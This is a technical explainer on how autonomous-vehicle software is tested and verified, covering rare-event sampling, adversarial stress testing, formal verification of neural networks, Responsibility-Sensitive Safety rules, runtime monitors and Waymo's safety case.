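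Engineers can instead draw cut-ins at random, as often as real traffic produces them, and count the failures. If the software fails with probability p and they make n runs, the standard error of their estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare failure this is about 1/√(pn) of p itself. Setting it to 10% gives

n ≈ 100/p

If the software fails in one cut-in per million, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million random runs, of which only about 100 end in failure. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of the true rate takes almost four times as many. Kalra and Paddock's mileages are so large for the same reason. Safer software also needs more runs, because halving the failure rate doubles the number needed to measure it equally precisely.

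### Making dangerous events common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common in the simulator than on the road, then correcting for this in the count. Each run x gets a weight

w(x) = P(x)/q(x)

where P is the probability of the run in real traffic and q its probability in the simulator. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

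Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than five metres, and the software crashes in 1% of those and in no others. The true rate is one crash per million cut-ins. If the simulator makes half of all cut-ins that tight, one run in 200 ends in a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate still averages one in a million, but reducing its error to 10% takes 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

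The weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequency of tight cut-ins in real traffic. If tight cut-ins actually happen once in 1,000 times, the estimate is ten times too low, and more runs won't correct it. The estimate can also be misleading if engineers misjudge which situations are dangerous. If the software sometimes crashes after a wide cut-in too, each such crash has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times that of a crash after a tight one. Until a crash of this kind occurs in the simulation, the estimate will look precise even though it is too low.

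Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Engineers might measure how often the cars come within two seconds of a collision, then start new runs from those moments and measure how often they come within one second, and so on. If a one-in-a-million crash is split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, about 32,000 runs would be enough to estimate its probability in the ideal case.

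### Looking for the likeliest failure

Engineers sometimes want to find specific failures they can fix, rather than measure a failure rate. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes a survey of methods for finding them by Anthony Corso, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and colleagues there and at NASA. The least demanding methods look for any failure. Corso considers this suitable for aviation but not for city driving, where "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash." For example, no software can avoid hitting a pedestrian who leaps from behind a van one metre ahead. More useful methods look for the most likely failures or estimate the probability of failure. Only two of the nine tools then available did either.

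Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure. Researchers first used it on collision-avoidance software for aircraft. A second program controls everything in the simulation that could vary, such as a pedestrian's pace or the noise in a sensor, and chooses a disturbance xₜ at every step. After each run it receives a score of roughly

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + … − penalty

where P(xₜ) is how probable that disturbance would be in ordinary conditions. The penalty is zero if the car crashed. Otherwise it is large, and larger the further the car was from crashing, so that a near-miss steers the program towards a crash. Over many runs, reinforcement learning or a tree search raises the score.

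A crash that needs a pedestrian to do three one-in-a-hundred things has a probability of one in a million. The program scores it below a crash that needs only a one-in-a-thousand stumble, so engineers see the stumble first. But the probability of the most likely failure is a poor measure of the total risk. Ten thousand different failures with a probability of one in a million each would add up to 1%, ten times the risk from the stumble.

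Corso told Stanford HAI that confidence in a system grows the longer such a search runs without finding a failure. How much it should grow depends on how good the search is, since a poor one can miss failures that exist.

### The curse of rarity and dense reinforcement learning

In *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng of the University of Michigan argue that safety-critical events are so rare that nearly all driving data contains no information about them. They see this rarity as the source of most other difficulties in autonomous driving, including problems in perception, prediction, decision-making and testing.

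A program that learns to provoke crashes in simulation gets the same result, no crash, from almost every run, so the few useful runs are lost among the rest. This problem is separate from the size of the state space. Computers can handle some enormous state spaces, including that of Go, which has about 10³⁶⁰ states according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). But every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that a program can learn from.

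Feng and colleagues delete the uneventful moments from the training data. At each step, their program calculates a rough upper estimate of the chance that the car under test will crash within about a second. If the chance is negligible, the program drops that step and joins the critical steps on either side of it. In one experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward of 20 for each crash. The program discarded 99.3% of all steps, including every step of four-fifths of the runs. The network learned to cause crashes, but an identical network trained on all the steps did not.

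This works because the deleted steps contribute only noise. Liu and Feng prove that if those steps add nothing on average to what the network should learn, removing them leaves the average unchanged and reduces the variance to at most the fraction of steps kept. Keeping 0.7% of the steps therefore cuts the variance by a factor of at least about 140.

Measuring how often crashes would happen is harder than causing them, so the researchers combined the method with importance sampling. The surrounding cars drive as recorded human drivers do, except that at critical moments the network may give one of them a higher chance of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change. Each altered choice multiplies the run's weight in the estimate by the ratio of the choice's original probability to its altered one. The network is restricted to critical moments because, if it altered thousands of choices,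 the weights would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate.

The network's reward for this task is zero or negative, with a penalty for each crash in proportion to the crash's weight. A heavy weight means the simulator produces that kind of crash too rarely compared with real traffic. The average penalty matches the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change, so a smaller penalty means fewer tests are needed. A network rewarded simply for crashes could have repeated one easy kind of crash indefinitely. The researchers also found that the network should not learn only from runs it had directed itself. When it did, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low.

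In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. With ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed in about one test in six million, and it took 190 million tests to estimate this rate to within 30%. With the trained traffic, it crashed in about one test in 300, and 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer, gave the same precision. The total distance driven fell from 76 million kilometres to 36,000. In a model of a busy German roundabout, the reduction was by a factor of about 2,400.

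After weighting, the two kinds of traffic gave matching rates for each type of crash. However, the ordinary simulation of 234 million tests contained only about 37 crashes, so the true rates could still differ by a third overall and by more for any single type. The benchmark was also a simulation, and the method gives an unbiased estimate of how often the car would crash in the researchers' traffic model. They treat this model as representative of the real world because they built it from recorded driving. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the work dealt mainly with moving objects and the shape of the road, though it could be extended to weather. It did not cover fog and glare, which trouble Tesla's cameras.

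### Testing the decision to wait or go

Engineers can also calculate where the hardest cases lie. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* for four open-source systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They focused on moments when a car must choose between waiting and going, such as when it joins a main road.

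The car can go safely if it can reach the main road before the next vehicle arrives and then stop behind any vehicle ahead. Both conditions depend on how quickly it accelerates and brakes. By the study's figures, a stationary car running Apollo takes 6 seconds to cover 30 metres and reaches 10.5 metres per second. If the arriving vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, it has to be at least 90 metres away. The car then needs about 19 metres to stop. These distances mark the hardest case the car can still handle. If the software passes there, it should also pass whenever the other vehicles are farther away, so a few tests near these distances could replace a huge number elsewhere.

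The researchers ran 14,506 tests around such boundaries and found defects in 27% of them. The defects included collisions, breaches of traffic rules, software failures and cars that got stuck.

| Situation | Tests | Tests with a defect | Tests with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 403 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 221 |
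| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 0 |

The tests were chosen to be hard, and real traffic would seldom produce the same situations, so these percentages are not crash rates. Commercial systems may also be much better than open-source ones. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and say only that their results agree with what people have seen on real roads.

One of Apollo's failures shows how small a dangerous region can be. Apollo was driving a stationary car that was waiting to merge. It waited when the arriving vehicle started 85 metres away and merged safely when that vehicle started 95 metres away. At 90 metres, the result depended on the space beyond the junction. Apollo merged safely if there was another vehicle 5 to 30 metres ahead, but if the road was clear for 90 metres or more, it set off late and hit the side of the arriving vehicle. A random search or a grid with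 a point every 40 metres could easily have missed this failure.

Autoware never changed lanes in any of its 381 tests, so the tests found no lane-changing defects. It would have received a perfect score for lane changing if the tests had checked only for collisions.

### When a pass or a failure means little

The same team, Li, Sifakis and colleagues, considered this problem more generally in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). They distinguish false acceptance, in which software passes although it drives badly, from false rejection, in which it fails a test that no car could pass.

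False acceptance is easy to produce. In the paper's example, two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed, each ignoring the other, and collide only if their distances from the merge differ by no more than ten metres. If each starts at a random point within 100 metres of the merge, they miss each other 81% of the time, so a car that cannot detect other vehicles would pass about four tests in five. The researchers therefore argue that a test should count only if the car would have failed by carrying on as it was, and that crash-free miles alone can be superficial evidence.

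False rejection is common in tests where a program controls the other vehicles and tries to cause a crash. Li and colleagues collected counts from earlier work, including 192 crashes found by the tool AV-Fuzzer, of which 151 were the fault of the vehicles the tool controlled. In another method, where the other vehicles kept a constant speed, those vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. Crash counts can also include the same fault many times. A third tool found 52 crashes that came from only four distinct situations.

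To avoid false rejections, the team tests cars only in what it calls nominal conditions, where everyone else obeys the traffic rules and there are no roadworks. This is fair to the software but excludes Elaine Herzberg's crossing in Tempe, the hit-and-run driver in San Francisco, and traffic cones. A robotaxi has to cope with such events, so these tests can only be part of the evidence.

The researchers then examined whether software that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. They tested the four earlier systems and four end-to-end models. All four end-to-end models passed some hard tests but failed easier versions, in up to 7.3% of tests for one kind of situation. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. LMDrive, an end-to-end model that uses a language model, merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the junction. When the researchers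 added another vehicle behind that one, which should have made no difference, LMDrive waited. The wait was harmless, but it is as much a problem for testing as a crash would be, because engineers can't assume that a system will ignore details that shouldn't affect its decision.

The team also checked whether a car that brakes safely from one speed would do so if it started braking from any point along the way. Seven of the eight systems failed this check. Apollo, for instance, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second than it needed after slowing to that speed from 30. A car that has just started braking must build up brake pressure, which a car already braking has done. By a rough calculation from the limits in the 2024 study, this explains most of the 26 metres. It still complicates testing, because engineers have to account for the current braking force as well as speed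 and distance.

Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible at present and that developers should design driving software to be testable. They think this is feasible for conventional decision-making software, but they can't see how anyone would ensure that an end-to-end model is testable.

### Coverage of a continuous space

Testers of conventional software can measure coverage by counting the branches they have exercised. In driving, speeds and distances vary continuously, so any finite set of tests covers a zero fraction of the possible scenarios, and coverage has to be defined in a weaker sense.

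Engineers can measure test coverage by listing the kinds of junction, road user and manoeuvre and checking that they have tested every combination. This exposes some obvious gaps. CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, as Li and colleagues note, so random routes will rarely include one. But a combination such as "roundabout, cyclist, rain" may count as tested after a single run.

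Coverage can also mean the region for which the tests support a conclusion. If software is rational in the 2025 paper's sense, passing one test near the boundary covers every easier case. Otherwise, the conclusion has to be statistical. *QUANTIVA* (2024), by a different team (Li, Qin and colleagues), presents a method that needs no knowledge of how the software works.

Suppose engineers want the car to stay at least 0.2 metres from the vehicle in front whenever that vehicle brakes. They choose random combinations of speed, braking and so on, run each one and record the smallest gap. They then train a small neural network to predict the smallest gap from the combination, and measure its largest error λ on K fresh samples. If

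K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

then, with confidence 1 − η, the prediction is wrong by more than λ for at most a share ε of all combinations. For ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, K is about 1,600. The small network is simple enough to analyse completely. If its predicted gap never falls below 0.2 metres plus λ, the car is safe in at least 99% of combinations, with 99.9% confidence. Where that fails, the method divides the space into cells and looks for a guarantee or an actual failure in each. Applied to InterFuser, one of the end-to-end models that the 2025 paper also tested, it certified five scenarios as safe and exposed three oddities in the model's behaviour that ordinary testing would hardly detect.

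K does not depend on the number of scenario parameters, so 1,600 samples would be enough for eight or twelve, though the small network may be harder to train with twelve. The guarantee still allows 1% of situations to be handled unsafely, so a fleet that meets a million such situations a year could handle 10,000 of them unsafely and still satisfy it. Reducing ε to one in a million raises K to almost 16 million, so the curse of rarity applies again. The 1% also refers to the combinations the engineers sampled, which may differ from those on the road.

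### Generating what the sensors would record

In many simulations the software receives a list of objects with exact positions. This is enough for testing a planner, but it leaves out perception errors, which contributed to the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, and it can't test an end-to-end model, which needs images to drive. Simulators such as CARLA draw the images with a video-game engine, and the results look artificial. Developers can also reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions and show it from slightly different positions. These images are realistic near the original route but degrade if the car turns into a street that the cameras barely recorded.

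A learned world model removes the need to build the scene. It is a neural network trained on many recordings to predict what the sensors will record next, given what they have just recorded and how the car moves. The driving software receives the predicted images and chooses an action, and the world model generates the next images from that action. This loop can continue along a route that no car has driven. As in imitation learning, each prediction depends on the previous one, so errors can build up over a long run.

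Waymo announced a model of this kind in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can alter a scene by changing the driving command, rearranging the road and traffic, or describing what they want in words. Because Genie 3 was trained on a much broader range of video than Waymo's cars have recorded, the company can generate events its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

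This partly fills gaps in the data, but it is hard to know how far to trust the result. An elephant in a generated image may look right to a person, but Waymo has no lidar recording of one to compare with the generated lidar points. If those points are too sparse, the software might miss an elephant in simulation that it would detect in reality, and if they are too tidy, it might detect one that it would really miss. A world model's scenes can reveal faults, but they can't show how often elephants appear, so they can't supply the P required for importance sampling.

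### Errors in the simulator

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a simulator built from data may lack the events that matter. No search can find a failure that the simulator can't produce, and importance sampling can't raise a probability of zero. If simulated pedestrians only walk, run and stand still, no run will show one being thrown over the hood of a Nissan into a robotaxi's path. Cruise's software could have passed every test in such a simulator. Searching can't add events that the engineers left out, but it does find unusual combinations of the ones they included. This is valuable because the San Francisco crash was largely a combination of ordinary events.

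A simulator can also include an event but model it inaccurately. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that some of the open-source systems assumed unrealistically strong acceleration or braking. At 20 metres per second, a simulated car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared stops in 22 metres, while a real one that manages 7 needs 29. The real car would therefore hit a pedestrian 25 metres ahead whom the simulated car would avoid. Errors in the other direction produce false failures, as the faulty drivers in AV-Fuzzer did. False failures waste time, but engineers can see them and check whether they are real. Hidden failures are harder to catch because the test appears to pass.

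Simulator flaws matter more when a program searches for crashes, because it will also exploit any flaw that leads to one. For example, it may produce a crash by making a simulated car change lanes faster than a real car could. Engineers can limit the program to manoeuvres recorded from real drivers, but this excludes manoeuvres that drivers make only in an emergency.

There is less evidence that simulated results carry over to the road than the claims made for simulation suggest. Feng and colleagues went further than most by driving a real car, a Lincoln running Autoware, around a highway track and an urban track while a computer added virtual traffic. They report that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The car's brakes, tyres and delays were real, so the tests would have revealed errors in the simulated vehicle. But they did not test the two most doubtful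 parts of a simulation, what the sensors record and how people behave, because the car's cameras and lidar could not detect the virtual vehicles and the virtual drivers came from the same traffic model as before.

In road experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, scores on disturbed recordings predicted the car's driving poorly, which is some reason for caution about simulated sensor data. Closed-loop simulation should predict driving better, but it still needs to be checked against the road separately for each kind of event.

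Such checks are possible only for events common enough to appear in road records. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would contain about 27 cases of something that happens once every 10 million miles, enough to check a simulated rate to within about 40%. An event that happens once in a billion miles would probably not appear in that record, and engineers depend on the simulator most for such events.

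## Mathematical proofs about driving software

A proof can cover situations that no simulator has run. A program called a verifier takes a trained network and a range of inputs, and tries to prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in the range. If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out even the small share of exceptions that statistical guarantees from simulation allow.

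### Every input in a region

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once you fix which units are on, the network reduces to a set of linear formulas, and a computer can quickly find the largest and smallest values of a linear formula over a region. The difficulty is that a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

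Verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Each of its two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but loose, because the two units are never on together and y never exceeds 1. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the verifier splits the region at zero. Only one unit can be on in each half, so the bound falls to 1 in both. Verifiers repeat these two steps, bounding and splitting, until they have a proof, find an input that breaks the property (a counterexample) or run out of time. In the worst case, each further unit doubles the number of pieces.

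### Networks that advise aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

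The researchers specified ten properties and checked 171 combinations of property and network. They proved 130, found counterexamples to 36 and ran out of time on five. Two of the properties concerned an aircraft directly ahead, and the proofs showed that 42 networks would never output "clear of conflict" in the situations these properties described. The slowest property took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

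Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 broke the same property, which stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the written property. The remaining counterexample was a real disagreement with the original table, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

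The proofs are about the advice and don't show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision. The verifier also used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never affected a result.

### What current tools can prove

Verifiers have since improved a great deal. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on these and on four sets of questions about image networks.

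| Network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

What can be proved about a network depends on how much of the picture is allowed to change, as well as on the number of weights. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, and the questions about them allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness scale, which a person would not notice. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. All of these networks are far smaller than driving models such as Alpamayo 1.5.

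A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions but gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. The transformer questions mostly left out pictures with a known counterexample, so they would rarely expose a false proof. The organisers would like tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

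Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's networks for small photographs, trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly. The verifier could prove that 66.0% of the pictures would keep their correct label under any such change. For a network with the same architecture, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

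### Steering between test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to prove properties of neural networks that steer a car. They trained four networks in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network only on clear images and the other also on images with fog, night and low sun. The networks turn a small part of the front camera's image into a steering angle, and a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. To keep the networks small enough to verify, the team first trained a larger network and then trained the small ones to copy it. The small networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

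The team could not ask the verifier about every possible image of fog, so they defined a much narrower set. At regular points along the road, they rendered one clear image and one foggy image from exactly the same camera position. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear)

Here s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog), and the team did the same for night and low sun, so the verifier has to cover one unknown number at each point instead of thousands of independent pixels. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 intervals and used an established method, CROWN, to bound the steering in each. CROWN replaces each ReLU unit with straight lines that lie above and below its true output.

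The limit on steering comes from the width of the lane. A car in the middle of the simulated lane has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. If the steering is wrong by a constant small angle δ (in radians) for T seconds, the car moves sideways by about

v²T²δ / 2L

where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. The team set T to 1.85 seconds, which makes the largest tolerable error 0.84 degrees. The verifier certifies a network if fog can't shift its steering by more than this on average over the whole road, compared with its own steering on clear images. This has to hold even if the fog has a different strength at every point. On the arterial road there were 133 points, so ten strengths at each would give 10¹³³ combinations. Each calculation took a few minutes.

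Ghalan and colleagues compared the certificates with simulated drives in full-strength fog, night and low sun.

| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
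| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial | All four conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The two agreed in ten of twelve cases. In the other two cases, the car drove safely, but the team found combinations of strengths, varying from point to point, that pushed the average error about 20% over the limit. No drive could have included these combinations, because CARLA applies the same fog to the whole road, although real fog does come in patches. The agreement on the highway is less impressive because the researchers chose T from the drives on that road, but they report that the highway verdicts hold over a fairly wide range of T values.

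The paper's title refers to two results for the arterial network trained on clear images. Full-strength fog produced 0.69 times the tolerable error and full-strength low sun 0.37 times, so a check at full strength alone would have certified both. The worst errors came from blends and exceeded the limit, at 1.01 times for 41% fog and 1.87 times for 60% low sun. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test conditions. But the simulated car left its lane at full strength, and the team has not yet driven it on the blends, so the blends can't have caused those failures. The car may have drifted and then received images from positions the proof doesn't cover, or the network's errors may have been large in a few places but small on average.

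Averaging also weakens the guarantee. Suppose low sun makes the steering wrong by ten times the limit at three neighbouring points and has no effect at the other 130. The average is only 0.23 of the limit, so the network would receive a certificate, but the car would leave its lane in about 0.6 seconds. The team first judged each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. A certificate is a proof about average steering, and only the simulated drives link it to staying in the lane. In the one arterial case that received a certificate, the car used up its entire spare width.

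The blends are also artificial, since mixing a clear image equally with a night image doesn't produce a realistic image of dusk. The team left out rain because CARLA draws it with random movement that two fixed images can't represent. The networks don't brake, and the proof doesn't cover other traffic or the intersections on the route. Even so, the approach shows how a developer might cover a continuous range of conditions around existing images.

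### No formula for a pedestrian

Ghalan and colleagues could state their property mathematically because it compares a network's steering on a foggy image with its steering on the clear one. A proof that fog barely changes the steering doesn't make the network safe if it steers wrongly on the clear image. For perception, it would be more useful to prove that the network detects every pedestrian, but this would require a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one.

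For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles, so a few inequalities are enough to state the property. The competition's simplified object detector takes a 52-by-52-pixel picture in three colours, which is 8,112 numbers. No known set of inequalities on those numbers separates pictures with a person from pictures without one.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a picture with a known label and prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of it. This rules out some deliberate attacks, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of pictures already collected. Enlarging the neighbourhoods doesn't solve the problem because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, one large enough to include a night-time version of a scene also contains images that no camera could produce.

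Another approach uses a network to generate the images. In one set of competition questions, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate matches. The property concerns five meaningful numbers, much as in ACAS Xu. The leading tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving eight and finding counterexamples to twelve. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they provide no evidence about a vehicle lying on its side if the generator never produces such a picture.

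### A following distance with a proof

Engineers can avoid the problem of defining images by proving something about distances and speeds, and applying it to whatever the learned planner proposes. The best-known set of rules for this is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based it on five common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is limited. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and it leads to a minimum following distance:

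d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

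Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s². Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 31² / 8 − 30² / 16 = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front works by induction. When the gap shrinks to d, the rear car can still stop without hitting the front car, even if the front car brakes at its limit and the rear car accelerates for the whole response time, because d was calculated for that case. The rear car resumes normal driving once the gap is safe again, even if it has to stop and wait first. The same argument then applies the next time the gap shrinks to d.

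The rule also takes little computation to apply in traffic. The software calculates the permitted acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, for example, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

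Other researchers have made the logic of RSS more rigorous. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had expressed the rules as equations of motion without formalising them in logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) then used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to check the safety of RSS in the direction of travel. Its method also extends the proof to executable code and produces monitors that check whether a simulated car's behaviour fits the assumptions of the mathematical model.

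### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in about 6 metres less, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at 7 m/s (16 mph). If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 119 metres. With a gap of 79 metres, it could hit the front car at about 15 m/s.

A developer could choose more cautious values, but then the car might obstruct traffic. If the software assumes that the front car can stop instantly, the required gap grows to 135 metres. Other drivers will move into a space that long, and the car will have to fall back each time. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², however, 19 metres is enough. A proof can't determine which distance is right, because the rear car can't know how hard the one ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the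 values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

Even with good values, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. A car boxed in on a busy highway can't stop another car from swerving into it. The paper shows that no crashes would happen if every road user followed the rules, but people step out against red lights and are sometimes hit.

The proof also assumes that perception supplies correct positions and speeds. When Tesla's FSD failed to detect a vehicle ahead in poor visibility, a following-distance rule using the same perception would have had no distance to measure and let the car continue.

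Mobileye tries to reduce the testing needed by having at least two independent sensing subsystems detect every object. The company aims for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and claims that it could validate the sensing for this target with about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If two subsystems fail independently, and each fails dangerously in one hour out of 32,000, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But heavy fog impairs cameras and lidar together, and multiplying the two probabilities then greatly understates the risk.

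### Monitors that override a learned planner

A runtime monitor applies such rules while the car drives. The learned planner proposes a path, and the monitor checks it against the current list of objects. If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the monitor chooses another path or switches to a simple fallback, such as braking. In the example above, the monitor would not restrict the planner at a gap of 90 metres, but at 79 metres it would take control and make the car brake at 4 m/s² or more. The proof covers the monitor and the fallback, so it holds whatever the network proposes, and a larger network doesn't make the proof harder. Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to RSS, cites it alongside later proposals, including a version of RSS for uncertain perception.

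The fallback must also be safe, which Cruise's pullover in San Francisco was not. A monitor must intervene early enough for braking to work, but each unnecessary intervention risks the kind of rear-end collision that worried Uber.

Many monitors have no proof. The final check in Sural and Rajkumar's DriveSafer only picks the safest of a few candidate paths, so if all of them are dangerous, the car still gets a dangerous path. The check takes the positions of other road users from an added layer of the same model the planner uses, so one perception error can affect both the planner and the check. DriveSafer has been tested only on a benchmark. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

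Companies have published little about the monitors in their cars. Waymo says its monitor, a validation layer, is partly based on AI, so a simple proof like the one for RSS would not cover all of it. Mobileye's 2017 paper describes a driving system designed to obey RSS but doesn't show how the company's production cars behave. Ordinary automatic emergency braking can do a similar job when it runs alongside a self-driving system, as Volvo's did in Uber's test cars after the Tempe crash.

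## How Waymo decides that its cars are safe enough to release

Mathematical proofs cover only parts of a driving system, and even Waymo's large fleet would need more than a year to show that one software version causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo therefore has to rely on weaker evidence whenever it decides whether to update its software or enter a new city.

Waymo's standard is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase it takes from industry standards and regulation. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances. A car can therefore meet the standard and still crash occasionally. Waymo set out its methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) and has since published papers on how it argues for safety and approves releases, all of which are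 the company's own accounts. Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company described its software's design in December 2025 to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

### Faults and unknown situations

ISO 26262, one of two international standards that divide up the hazards, covers malfunctions, such as a computer that crashes or a sensor that reports the wrong speed. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm. Worse ratings require more rigorous design and testing. The third rating traditionally depends on a driver, who can brake if the cruise control malfunctions. A robotaxi has no driver, and *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023),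 a paper by Waymo staff, notes that the industry has not yet agreed on how to credit a driverless car for controlling a hazard itself.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation. It sorts situations into four groups.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Engineers have checked that the car copes | The car copes, but nobody has checked |
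| Unsafe | Engineers know the car doesn't cope, and can redesign it or keep it away | The car doesn't cope, and nobody knows |

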